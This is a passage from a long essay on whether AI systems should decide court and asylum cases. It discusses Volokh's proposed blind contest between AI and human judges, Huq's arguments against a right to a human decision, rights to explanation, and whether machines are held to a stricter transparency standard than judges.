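Sunstein's examples are predictions that researchers can check against later events. Legal rulings can't be checked this way, so *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker who raced a steam drill in an American folk song. A program and, say, ten average judges write opinions in the same cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, then assesses the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge. It need not match the best judge, because a court system cannot put its best judge in every courtroom.

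Volokh has the panel judge opinions by how persuasive they are rather than whether they are correct, because experts disagree about correctness and many legal questions have more than one defensible answer. But an expert can always say whether an opinion convinced them that its result was right. The program would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, then choose the result whose opinion was most persuasive.

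Disputed facts need a different test, since a convincing account of events may be false. The contestants would watch recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know what happened, for instance because decisive evidence turned up later, and the panel would count how often each contestant got the facts right.

Volokh would introduce such a program gradually. It would start by drafting opinions for judges, and if the judges hardly ever needed to change its drafts, it could take over the decisions. He compares this to a law firm that promotes a junior lawyer to partner and stops checking every document they write. He suggests businesses could try AI arbitrators first, and he thinks American courts would need constitutional amendments before they could use AI judges.

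Volokh also answers the objection that a program cannot really follow a rule because it has no commitment to the rule and no experience of the life that gives the rule meaning. He imagines two AI judges. Hal contains the rules of law and instructions for applying them, while Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against past cases. If a panel of experts finds Robby's opinions more consistent with the law, Volokh would choose Robby. He treats mercy the same way. The panel can look for the most compassionate decisions, and a defendant benefits from a compassionate decision whether or not the judge feels compassion.

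Volokh thinks a program could be prejudiced, but he points out that prejudice would be easier to find in a program than in a person. Testers can give a program the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race, and erase its record of the first run. They cannot reliably do this with a human judge. He takes hacking more seriously, because one program might decide every case in a state, so corrupting it would benefit an attacker far more than bribing one judge.

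Later experiments make a weakness in the test clearer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that one model can write opposite rulings that both look sound. Volokh distinguishes between admiring an argument and being persuaded by it, but in a close case, a reader who saw only one of those rulings might be persuaded by it, whichever side it took. The panel would then be judging how well the program writes rather than whether it chose the right result. Showing the panel the best opinion for each side would help.

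Even then, the panel's own views would limit what the test could prove. If retired judges were too sceptical of claimants from a certain country, a program with the same scepticism would do well. Volokh replies that fallible people choose human judges too. This is a fair defence of using the test to select judges, but a program could still pass without making fewer mistakes than human judges. Tasioulas also notes that, when he was writing, no system had passed anything like Volokh's test. Most experiments since then have compared models with past decisions or had people grade their work, both easier tests than a blind contest against judges.

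### The cost of waiting

Even if a program is only as good as a judge, its speed could be a strong reason to use it. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Asylum tribunals also have long queues.

If 400 of 1,000 people in immigration detention had valid asylum claims, and a tribunal took six months to decide every case correctly, those 400 people would still spend a combined 200 years in detention. With a program that took a week, the total would be less than eight years. If the program were equally accurate, it would be hard to justify making them wait for the tribunal.

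Suppose, though, that the program wrongly refused 5% of the valid claims. It would save about 192 years of detention, but the state would send 20 people back to persecution. Most people would probably prefer the tribunal, because someone released late has lost less than someone tortured or killed. Speed can also cause mistakes, since some claimants need time to find a lawyer or get documents from home.

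Delay has more mixed effects on people outside detention. Those with valid claims may spend years unable to plan their lives or bring their families to safety, while those with invalid claims gain time in the country. An authority could also shorten the wait by hiring more judges, or by using software only to release people and grant clear claims, leaving every refusal to an official.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese thinks many people would choose the faster system. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he notes that customers who use eBay's automated dispute-resolution tool are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. He predicts that people may one day demand a right to a decision by a machine. But eBay's customers mostly argue over modest sums and can shop elsewhere if they dislike the tool, while a person in immigration detention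 cannot choose another authority.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) considers four possible justifications for such a right.

Accuracy could justify limits on automated decisions if people made fewer mistakes than machines. Huq thinks the evidence often suggests that machines make fewer, at least for predictions such as those in bail hearings. He argues that if a machine is inaccurate or makes more mistakes about one racial group, the remedy is a better machine. Handing the decision back to people could lead to more errors, distributed just as unequally.

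The second possible justification is the interest of the person affected by the decision. That person may want to take part for its own sake, but Huq doubts that a human decision-maker shows them more respect. Many defendants find court procedure as baffling as any algorithm, and an official who ranks them in a few minutes may dislike them. Being assessed by a machine, which has no feelings toward them, could be less humiliating. A defendant may also hope that a human will show mercy, but has no right to it.

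The person may instead have information that the machine lacks. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake emerged only because one official took the trouble to investigate. Huq accepts that her case is troubling, but argues that a right of appeal must be judged by all its effects. People whom the machine rightly refused would also appeal, and a reviewer cannot easily tell them from people like Taylor. Wealth or education may determine who appeals.

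Suppose a machine refuses 500 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. The reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 mistakes but also reverses 45 of the 450 correct refusals, so the number of mistakes rises from 50 to 65. Huq compares the American federal sentencing guidelines to a very simple algorithm, and he thinks something similar happened after 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow them. Differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and almost doubled in some places. He concedes that these differences do not by themselves prove that the sentences are wrong.

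This argument depends on how one weighs the mistakes. If the 500 claims were for asylum, the appeals would save 30 people from persecution and let 45 people stay who did not qualify. Refugee law treats a wrong refusal as much worse than a wrong grant, so the appeals would be worthwhile even though they increased the total number of mistakes. In a bail system, the 45 might include people who would commit violent crimes, and Huq's objection would be much stronger.

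He adds that an appeal achieves little when only a fixed list of facts is legally relevant, and that reviewing cases one at a time may delay repairs to the system. When a database entry is wrong, the authority should correct the database, but it may learn of the error only because somebody like Catherine Taylor complains.

The third possible justification is that the state should act on reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq replies that officials often give no reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, usually gives none when it refuses to hear an appeal. He also thinks that automated decisions do have reasons behind them, but that these come earlier, when designers choose the machine's data and goal. That leaves open whether a person in detention is owed more. Huq's answer to the demand for individual treatment is more complicated, because he makes an exception for findings about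 the past.

The last possible justification for a right to a human decision concerns automation's effects on society. Machines make it cheaper for the state to use its powers, so it may use them more. They can also concentrate power, lead officials to trust software too much, and stop judges from developing the law case by case. Huq shares some of these worries but doubts that individuals separately exercising a right to a human decision could do much about them. He prefers system-wide remedies, such as frequent audits.

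He concludes that none of the four justifies a general right to a human decision, but accepts two limits on machines. An authority should not use one where there is no measurable quantity to predict or too little reliable data, or where the decision requires a moral judgment. Within those limits, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by a machine that does not rely on flawed data, meets the industry's performance standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* suggests that people should therefore be able to complain that the machine is systematically faulty, rather than that it got their own case wrong.

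The two limits exclude many court and immigration decisions. Huq's argument could cover a forecast of whether a defendant will miss a court date, because missed dates are measurable. It could also cover the forecast in a sentencing hearing, but not the judgment of what punishment the offender deserves. Asylum decisions have no recorded outcome to predict, and no one can apply a definition of persecution without moral judgment. Huq's limits therefore imply that authorities should not leave asylum claims to a machine.

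Volokh would allow machines to go further, since his panel can assess a moral judgment as easily as a technical one. Language models can now write about moral questions in ways that the prediction tools Huq had in mind could not, but this does not by itself make Huq's limit out of date, because it provides no way to check the models' answers. Volokh's panel would provide a check only if its members' agreement were good evidence that a moral judgment was right.

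### Judging people by statistics

A risk score is based on what people with similar records did. A defendant may object that the court should judge him by what he has done and what he is like, not by how other people behaved. The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao attributes much of the unease about replacing judges to the difference between showing that something is true of many people like you and showing that it is true of you. In a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, which Huq quotes, some participants thought it unfair for an algorithm to make any important decision from past data. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that relying on what can be counted changes the nature of a decision, because human lives are too complex to reduce to numbers.

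The usual reply is that judges generalise too. A judge who jails a defendant because he missed two hearings assumes that people who have missed hearings tend to miss more. Even a threat made in court is evidence of danger only because people who make threats sometimes carry them out. Volokh points out that judges distrust testimony from a party's close friends because, in their experience, friends are often biased. A judge may know facts that the score leaves out, such as the date of an operation that will keep the defendant in hospital, but the judge still needs generalisations to make a prediction from them. The complaint is then that the score uses too few facts, which a better tool might fix.

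The reply works well for predictions, but less well for findings about what someone has already done. Huq explains the difference with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes it is blue now because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees it is blue. If the screen was in fact another colour, the owner was unlucky, but the friend must have misperceived it somehow. The friend's evidence depended on the screen's actual colour, whereas the owner's would have been the same whatever the colour.

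Suppose an asylum official learns that 70% of claims from a certain region have been false. That figure would be the same whether or not the claimant in front of him was telling the truth. A hospital record of her injuries, by contrast, would probably not exist if nobody had hurt her. If he rejected her account because of the 70% figure, she could fairly object that he had not looked at what happened to her. She could make the same objection if a machine rejected it for that reason.

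Huq accepts that findings of blame may need evidence of the friend's kind, partly because punishment cannot deter people who would be punished whatever they did. He does not think this justifies a general right to a human decision, since the state mostly uses machine learning for predictions, and a machine can use evidence about the individual too. But asylum decisions depend heavily on whether a claimant's account of the past is true, so his concession matters more there than in a bail hearing.

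The philosopher Renée Jorgensen argues that treating people as individuals is compatible with using statistics, but requires that people can know in advance which facts will count against them and can avoid those facts by their own choices. A missed hearing could pass this test if the defendant was able to attend. Age, which strongly affects COMPAS scores, fails it because nobody can choose to be older. Judges who treat youth as a sign of danger would face the same objection. Removing age from the tool would probably make it less accurate, so Jorgensen's test conflicts with the view that only the number and seriousness of mistakes matter.

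### A machine that makes fewer mistakes than any judge

Most of these objections concern faults that engineers might one day fix. To see what would remain, suppose a machine makes bail decisions with fewer mistakes of every kind than the best judge. It is secure, decides immediately, and makes no more mistakes about one race than another. It correctly orders the detention of a man who would otherwise have attacked a witness. Does he have any grounds for complaint?

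The detainee cannot complain about the result, or that the machine exposed him to an unfair risk of a mistake, since any judge would have exposed him to a greater risk. He might think the law allows detention at too low a level of risk, but his objection would be to the legislature's decision, and he would have the same objection if a judge had applied the law.

He could point out, however, that nobody knows he was rightly detained. Sunstein says in his lecture that even a very good algorithm cannot show what will happen in an individual case. If nine in ten of the people detained on its predictions would have committed a crime, the tenth gets the same order, and nobody can observe what any of them would have done if released. So if the tenth person should have a chance to challenge the order, the man who would have attacked the witness must have one too. But this is still an argument about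 results, and Huq would reply that such challenges are worth having only if they correct more mistakes, or at least worse ones, than they cause.

To have a complaint that does not depend on mistakes, the man has to show that the way an authority decides matters in itself. Tasioulas thinks it obviously does sometimes. People have reason to choose their own life partner, for example, even if a government data analyst would choose better. He believes the main value of the rule of law is respect for people's ability to weigh reasons and act on them, and he asks whether a decision-maker without that ability can fully respect it in others. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it could accurately predict a good judge's ruling, because its prediction would come from correlations such as patterns of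 syntax in legal texts.

The example of the life partner shows that methods can matter, but not that a bail decision needs a human judge. People choose the partner they will live with, whereas a defendant never gets to decide his own bail. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument also raises the difficult question of what the defendant loses if the machine gives him the same ruling as the good judge. It must be something the judge would have given him besides the ruling, such as an explanation, a chance to answer back, or someone to hold responsible. Volokh would require the machine to provide written opinions, though he accepts that they might not describe how it reached its decisions.

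Some theorists make a version of the complaint that Huq admits he cannot completely answer. They hold that a state has a moral claim to people's obedience only if those people can take part in decisions about them. Huq is not convinced, but he says legal examples probably cannot refute this view, because it is a basic claim about what makes a state legitimate.

Even if the man's complaint is sound, the authority has to weigh it against the complaints of other people. Suppose that replacing the machine with judges would mean wrongly jailing 50 more people in every 1,000. Those 50 would lose months of their lives so that he and others could have a human decision. That would be very hard to justify if all he wanted was to see a judge's face. If he wanted to know why he was in jail and to dispute the answer, the authority might be able to let him do both and keep the machine.

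## Why a person is owed reasons

A court might be able to keep using a very accurate machine and still tell a defendant why he is in jail, depending on what counts as telling him. "Your score is 6" and a printout of the billions of numbers inside a language model are both answers of a sort, but he couldn't use either to argue his case. The kind of explanation he needs depends on what people do with reasons.

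### What people do with reasons

People use the reasons for a decision to find mistakes in it. Paul Zilly's lawyer knew that the COMPAS score was worth challenging because the judge had said in court what he thought of it. If the judge had announced only the length of the sentence, the lawyer would have had to guess the reasons for it.

Some people accept the facts but dispute the rule or how an official applied it. A defendant might agree that he missed two hearings but argue that the court should not count one of them because he was in hospital at the time.

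Reasons also help people plan. A defendant who learns that he is in jail because he has no fixed address can ask his sister for a room and apply for bail again. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, notes two related justifications from British common law. Reasons show other people how an authority is likely to decide in future, and they show the losing side whether it has grounds for an appeal.

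Losing parties may also want to know that someone listened. Tasioulas writes that when a judge answers a litigant's arguments, the litigant has some assurance that the judge considered them, even if they failed. He adds that reasons can show that a ruling matches the law because the court applied it, not by luck.

Higher courts need reasons too. Canada's Federal Court normally asks whether a refugee decision was reasonable, and it could hardly judge that from the result alone. It would have to rehear the whole case or trust the result. When it finds a legal mistake in the reasoning, it can correct that mistake for later claimants as well.

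### One refusal, with and without reasons

Suppose Nadia, a printer, applies for asylum. She says that police in her home town arrested her three times for printing an opposition party's leaflets, and beat her the third time. She has a hospital record of her injuries and a letter from a colleague who saw the third arrest. An official refuses her claim and gives these reasons:

- Nadia printed the leaflets, and the police twice held her overnight because of it.
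- The third arrest did not happen. She dated it to spring 2023, but the hospital record is from spring 2022.
- Two nights in a cell do not amount to persecution.
- Even if the police in her town would arrest her again, she could live safely in the capital, where a government report says that police leave the party alone.

Nadia realizes that she gave the date in her own country's calendar and the interpreter converted it to the wrong year. On appeal, a judge accepts that the third arrest happened and that her treatment amounted to persecution. But the latest evidence still shows that she would be safe in the capital, so she loses. In this example, the judge is right.

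Suppose software had decided the claim instead, and Nadia received this letter: "Refused. Probability of persecution on return: 4%. Required: 10%." Suppose also that the 4% is exactly right, although nobody could check it. The result is the same, but Nadia can do much less about it.

| What Nadia may want to do | With the official's reasons | With only the score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a mistake | Show that the interpreter got the year wrong | She does not know that anyone doubted the date |
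| Dispute the law | Argue that three arrests and a beating are persecution | She cannot tell what the system counted as persecution |
| Check that someone considered her evidence | Point out that the refusal ignores her colleague's letter | She cannot tell whether the letter affected the score |
| Appeal | Ask a judge to examine each reason | The judge must start again or trust the number |
| Plan | Watch for arrests in the capital, which would justify a new claim | She does not know that the capital mattered |

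If the 4% is right, as assumed in the example, someone who cares only about results could say that Nadia has lost only an appeal that was bound to fail. But a claimant whose true risk was 40%, and whom the system had scored at 4% by mistake, would receive exactly the same letter.

Nadia would lose some things even if the system made no mistake. A score that is right in May may be wrong by September if the police in the capital change their policy, and she would not know to watch for that change. One advantage of a score is that she is never called a liar. But the system may have treated her account as false, and she would have no way to find out or to clear her name.

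### The right to argue one's own case

Vredenburgh calls what Nadia has lost informed self-advocacy, the ability to influence rules, plan around them, and hold officials to account when they misapply them. Her example of someone without it is Josef K. in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without ever telling him the charge. He has no say in the rules, cannot avoid punishment by obeying them, and cannot show that the court has made a mistake.

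Her argument that this gives people a right to explanations runs roughly as follows:

1. A right limits what decision-makers may do. A limit deserves to be a right if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has costs that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept.
2. People have such an interest in informed self-advocacy when they deal with institutions they cannot avoid, where officials have more power than they do and know more about the rules. Punishment, for instance, is legitimate only if people had a chance to obey the law.
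3. Opaque institutions threaten that interest, whether the opacity comes from software or from bureaucracy.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
5. Their costs are tolerable.

Courts and immigration authorities are clear examples of unavoidable institutions. The claim that people need explanations is more debatable, because evidence of unfair treatment might be enough. Vredenburgh's example is Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm never received an explanation, but his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Most people who learned that they had scored "red" would not know whether the test was a fair basis for a decision, and neither would a defendant who learns that he is "high risk".

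Vredenburgh has fairly general explanations in mind. To hold an official to account, a person needs to know the rule and the main reasons for applying it. To plan, the person needs to know what tends to satisfy the rule. Robodebt, Australia's automated system for recovering welfare overpayments, shows that a general explanation can be enough to challenge a decision. The software spread people's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first six months and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the months when they rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their debts were wrong without knowing anything more about how the system had handled their own files.

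The burden of providing explanations is the hardest part of the argument. An explanation simple enough for most people to follow may leave out what mattered, while a complete one may be useful only to experts. Officials could write a different explanation for each person, but they would have to collect a great deal of information and document every detail of their decisions. Vredenburgh proposes that authorities may use a complicated system if they describe its rules in general terms and provide free experts to help people use the description. She quotes an Indiana state senator on what happened when the state automated its welfare offices. People received notices that accused them of "failure to cooperate", and no longer had a caseworker they could call to ask which form they had forgotten to sign.

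A simple description of a complicated system may also be somewhat false. Vredenburgh accepts this when the system distributes benefits, such as jobs, and each decision has lower stakes. When the stakes are high and the system distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply with the rules. Detention is a harm, so a bail system that nobody could explain would fail this test.

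The test fits asylum less neatly, because Nadia cannot comply with a rule by having had a different past. Her complaint is mainly about accountability, and a general explanation would not help her much. She could learn from "We refuse people who could live safely elsewhere in their country" that the capital mattered, but not that somebody disbelieved her about a date. An explanation of the general rule was enough for Robodebt's victims because the rule itself was the mistake, whereas asylum disputes are often about one person's facts. Vredenburgh allows that people may deserve more personal explanations when the consequences are more serious, and asylum seems a clear case.

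She also warns that explanations do little by themselves. Nadia could not use her four reasons without a right of appeal, and that right would be nearly useless if she had no idea whether to appeal.

### What the public must be able to find out

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, starts from the public instead of the person who receives the decision. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, choices and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. He argues that, except in an emergency, good results are not enough to justify using power. Those who hold power must also use it properly, for example by treating like cases alike, and must have the right to use it, which usually comes from the public's authorisation.

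Lazar thinks that a state could not be legitimate if its citizens had no way to discover whether it follows its own rules or has any authority, even if it always used power well. In his view, citizens who cannot tell whether officials are treating them as equals do not have equal relations with those officials, and people cannot authorise what they know nothing about. He imagines a town that secretly chooses 1,000 residents to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record. Lazar doubts that you would have any reason to obey if one of them ordered you to pick up rubbish that you didn't drop and could not prove that the town had appointed them.

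He concludes that power must meet a publicity requirement, meaning that reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine that officials are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Opaque software makes this harder to determine, so officials who use it must be able to explain which rules it applies, what data it learned from, and who made the choices behind it. They should also be able to say whether a tiny change in the input would have reversed the result. An authority that used a language model to decide appeals would therefore have to disclose how often the model reaches the opposite result when rerun on the same input.

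Lazar thinks authorities owe these explanations mainly to the public, but also to the people affected. The public does not need an explanation of every decision, as long as officials could give one if asked. An explanation of the whole system may be enough. If publishing it would help people cheat, officials can explain the system privately to the public's representatives.

An American immigration policy from 2025 seems to fail both Vredenburgh's test and Lazar's. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk describes how the State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas and other designated terrorist groups, and would revoke the visas of the students it identified. News outlets reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The students received no evidence or grounds for the decisions, so they had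 little to contest. The government also did not explain how it was using the software, so the public could not judge the policy.

Pamuk asks what the government should have disclosed. It could have given each student a counterfactual explanation, such as "if you had deleted this phrase, you would have kept your visa". Many computer scientists favour these explanations because they tell people how to get a different result. In this case, they would mostly teach other students what not to say, which would increase the government's power over them. Publishing the model's technical details would mainly help experts, many of whom work for the companies that build such systems.

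She instead wants officials to defend the system as a whole. They would have to say how they defined a terrorist sympathiser, what examples the software learned from, and whether it treats people from some countries more harshly. They would also have to say how many mistaken revocations they will accept to avoid missing one real sympathiser, the same choice involved in setting a threshold for bail.

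Pamuk also thinks Lazar's conditions are too easy to meet. In 2020 the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to predict the grades. Nearly 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest reductions. Yet the system had proper authority, followed rules and broke no discrimination law. The head of the exams regulator resigned, and people objected because they thought the system favoured private schools. This objection is political, and officials can answer it only by defending their choices.

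Neither version does enough for Nadia. She is not a citizen and cannot vote, so officials who explain the system only to the public are explaining it to people who will never face its decisions. Voters may be content with a system that is too harsh on her. Lazar does include due process among the conditions for legitimate power, so that a person facing an adverse decision can see the evidence and reasons and mount a defence. He would presumably object if Nadia received only a number. But her claim to reasons is safer if it belongs to her, as it does in Vredenburgh's argument, than if it depends on the public caring whether she gets them. Lazar regards the two arguments as complementary.

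### Explaining a system and justifying its decision

If Nadia asks for an explanation, the authority might give her one that is true but useless. Tasioulas separates four questions that help show why.

Northpointe presumably knows how COMPAS works, but the people who build a system that learns from large amounts of data may be unable to say why it produced a particular result.

**Can the person affected get at it?** A company may keep the explanation secret, or it may be too technical for anyone without training.

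**Does it justify the decision?** Researchers found that a program they had trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on whether there was snow in the picture. This explained its answers but did not justify them. Tasioulas also mentions Lex Machina, software that reportedly predicts the results of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. Its predictions may be very useful to a client deciding whether to sue, but a court that decided cases this way would not be applying patent law. Similarly, Nadia might learn that her score was only 4% because few people from her region had won asylum that year, which would not tell her whether she was in danger.

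One program could refuse Nadia because of her region, and a second could then write her a careful letter about the safety of the capital. Tasioulas calls such a justification "fool's gold" because it played no part in the decision.

Some philosophers think that this last question matters much less than it seems, and that people need justifications rather than explanations. Suppose a model recommends detaining a man because of his postcode. Even if his lawyer discovers this, she doesn't know whether detention is right, since the postcode may stand in for something relevant, such as a past address where he repeatedly broke bail conditions. If another program can give proper reasons for detention, and the judge checks them and agrees, the lawyer can argue with those reasons. On this view, how the model reached its recommendation matters no more than what first made the judge think of detention.

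This view is most convincing when a judge checks the reasons and adopts them. It is less convincing when software decides alone, or when the judge signs its output without checking it. Defenders of the view expect readers to be able to spot a bad decision, because any argument for it must contain a false fact or a faulty step. That would often be true of a plain mistake. But a language model can write sound-looking rulings for either side of a close case, and a reader may then have no error to find.

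A justification for each case can also hide a pattern across cases. Suppose the software refuses people from Nadia's region more often than others with equally strong claims, but gives a reason for each refusal that seems sound on its own. An auditor who compared the refusal letters might notice that an inconsistent date led to refusals for claimants from one region and not another, but no single claimant could. Lazar makes a related point when he rejects the idea that the public needs only justifications, because people may need an explanation most when a decision was unjustified.

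Whether a court decision needs a true explanation or only a plausible one depends on the purpose of contesting it. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) compares several theories of fair procedure. If the aim is to correct errors, a plausible but false explanation is harmful, because litigants will waste effort attacking factors that barely affected the result. If the aim is to respect litigants as people who can reason, a plausible explanation may be enough, since it gives them something to argue about. Litigants already argue with the reasons in a judgment rather than the judge's actual thinking, though whether judges deserve that leniency is a separate dispute.

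Technical methods for explaining automated decisions often produce explanations that are plausible but not necessarily accurate. One well-known method, LIME, changes the input slightly, measures how the output changes, and builds a simple model that behaves like the complicated one for similar inputs. The simple model may be wrong about other cases, and researchers can sometimes construct several plausible but conflicting explanations of the same system.

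Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that litigants need explanations that are specific to their case, understandable to them, and accurate about how the system works. They warn that explanations may otherwise become "procedural sedatives", which make people feel fairly treated while injustice continues.

That warning applies to all kinds of reasons, because reasons can be boilerplate. The official could have truthfully told Nadia that her account was "inconsistent with the evidence before us", and she would never have guessed that this referred to a calendar. Officials with many refusals to write may well rely on such phrases, so someone could fairly ask whether the reasons people get in practice are worth defending.

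Boilerplate reasons are worth less than good ones, but they are fairly easy to recognise. If the same paragraph would fit a hundred other claimants, it is not a reason for refusing this one, and an appeal judge can send the decision back for a proper answer. Language models make the problem harder to spot, because they can easily work Nadia's leaflets, her town and her hospital record into every paragraph, whether or not any of it affected the result. A court that accepted such letters would need another way to check whether the stated reasons mattered, for instance by correcting the date, running the case again and seeing whether the result changed.

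### When a clearer system makes more mistakes

The most serious objection to demanding reasons is that an opaque system may jail fewer innocent people. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 defendants, an opaque tool needlessly jails 80 and a tool that anyone can understand needlessly jails 100. Choosing the clear tool would give everyone a better explanation, but 20 more people would go to jail needlessly.

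People who raise this objection often draw a comparison with medicine, where most patients would rather have a drug that works for reasons nobody understands than a less effective one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that the comparison depends on three conditions: doctors can test the drug in trials, patients have good grounds to trust doctors, and both want the patient to get better. A bail tool meets the first condition only in part, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. An asylum system does not meet it at all, and a ministry under pressure to reduce immigration does not share the claimant's goal. If researchers cannot show that the opaque system is more accurate, the 20 people in the example may not exist.

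Giving reasons does not always mean sacrificing accuracy. For predicting reoffending, Rudin and colleagues argue that simple published models do as well as COMPAS. The conflict is more likely to be real for language models, and Metikoš and van Domselaar note that a court that insisted on models it could interpret directly might have to give up language models altogether. They also suggest that the clearer system could recover some of its lost accuracy, because litigants who understand a decision can point out its mistakes. For example, a clear tool might wrongly jail 100 people and an opaque one 80. If reasons helped 30 of the 100 get out, and only 5 of the 80 got out without reasons, the clear tool would leave 70 people needlessly detained and the opaque one 75. Huq would add that appeals also free some people whom the court was right to detain, so the court would have to count those too.

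Tasioulas accepts that gains in accuracy may sometimes outweigh what people lose when a machine cannot give proper reasons, and he thinks authorities have to weigh the two separately for each use.

Jesper Ryberg, a philosopher who writes about sentencing, doubts that opacity is always a serious moral problem. For example, a judge might receive a recommendation of three years from an opaque program, check it against the offence, the harm to the victim and the offender's record, and find that three years is appropriate. If the judge explains this in court, the offender knows why he is going to prison and can appeal against every step. It isn't obvious that he also needs to know how the program works.

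But the judge could probably have defended two years, or four, in nearly the same words. When the law allows a wide range, reasons that fit every sentence in it don't explain why the offender got this one. If a program chose the number, the most important part of the decision remains unexplained, and the offender might reasonably want to know why the sentence is three years rather than two. So the harm from opacity depends partly on how much the program determines the sentence, and it is small if the judge would have reached about the same figure alone.

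Whether a person is owed reasons also depends on the result. If an opaque program releases a defendant or grants Nadia asylum, neither has anything to contest. The public might still want to know whom the program favours, but officials could answer that with an account of the whole system. This also supports leaving only refusals to officials, provided that they do not treat the program's failure to approve a case as a reason to refuse it.

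## Whether machines are held to a stricter standard than people

The reasoning of judges who work without software is also hard to examine. A bail judge may jail a defendant after a few minutes and give one sentence of explanation, which may leave out what swayed her. If the law accepts this from a judge, critics of automation need to explain why it should not accept the same from a program.

### The double-standard argument

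Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt that critics have a good answer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human decision-makers are opaque. They can give reasons, but often construct them after the decision, and the reasons may not show what caused it.
2. People accept human decisions anyway, as long as the reasons are good enough for practical purposes such as an appeal.
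3. Software can give reasons of the same kind.
4. How much transparency to demand should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides.
5. Nobody should therefore reject software as opaque if it is no more opaque than the people who would otherwise decide.

Zerilli and colleagues criticize a 2018 report by a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Britain's parliament. The committee thought it unacceptable to use any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It would have let regulators insist on clearer systems even if they were less accurate. No court requires a judge to explain decisions that fully. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, and object only to demands for a kind of explanation that people cannot give either.

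Human judges' reasoning can be opaque too. A judge may decide what result is fair and then look for a precedent to support it. News coverage can influence judges about as much as jurors, even when they try to ignore it. A judge may tell an offender that his record counted heavily and his remorse only a little, without knowing how she arrived at those weights. Appeals uncover only some of this, because higher courts usually defer to a trial judge's discretion and her assessment of whether witnesses were truthful. Asylum decisions often depend on a similar assessment of the claimant.

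The claim that software can give similar reasons relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a house, and a complete record of her brain cells would not help them. Zerilli and colleagues think people need the equivalent from software, such as which facts counted for and against them, or what change would have reversed the result. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have got the lowest price if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. A court could tell a defendant how much his missed hearings raised his score.

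### The feeling of understanding a judge

Many people feel they understand how a judge decides but not how an algorithm does. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested whether they really do. They told 400 people recruited online that parole decisions involve estimating whether a prisoner will reoffend. Some read that a judge made the estimate, and others that an algorithm called COMPAS did. Half of each group rated how well they understood the process, from 1 to 7. The other half had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding.

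| Average rating | Judge | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Without explaining first | 5.35 | 3.96 |
| After trying to explain | 3.22 | 3.03 |

The gap fell from 1.39 points to 0.19 once people had tried to describe what a judge does. In a similar experiment, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find this risk easy to assess and others that they find it very hard. After trying to explain, the first group lowered their rating of the judge by 1.38 points and the second by 0.48. What participants were told did not significantly affect how far their ratings of the algorithm fell. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that people imagine how they would decide themselves and assume that a judge does much the same. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion about doctors in experiments with 2,699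 people.

People's feeling that judges are easier to understand than algorithms is therefore weak evidence that they are. But the experiments do not show that judges and algorithms are equally opaque, because the participants knew nothing about the particular judge or program. A defendant usually knows more. American federal law, for instance, requires a judge who orders detention before trial to give written reasons. Bonezzi and colleagues go too far when they write that judges have no obligation to explain their decisions.

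People can also overestimate how well they understand software. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that believing an explanation was available made people feel they understood an algorithm, even if they never read the explanation, and could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. An authority could therefore reassure people by offering explanations that very few of them read.

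Bonezzi and colleagues warn that society may lose out if it demands more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people. Young (2022) replies in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* that someone must first show that the algorithms are more accurate. She adds that people may trust judges because of their long training and competitive careers, without any illusion about how judges think.

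### What people can ask of a machine

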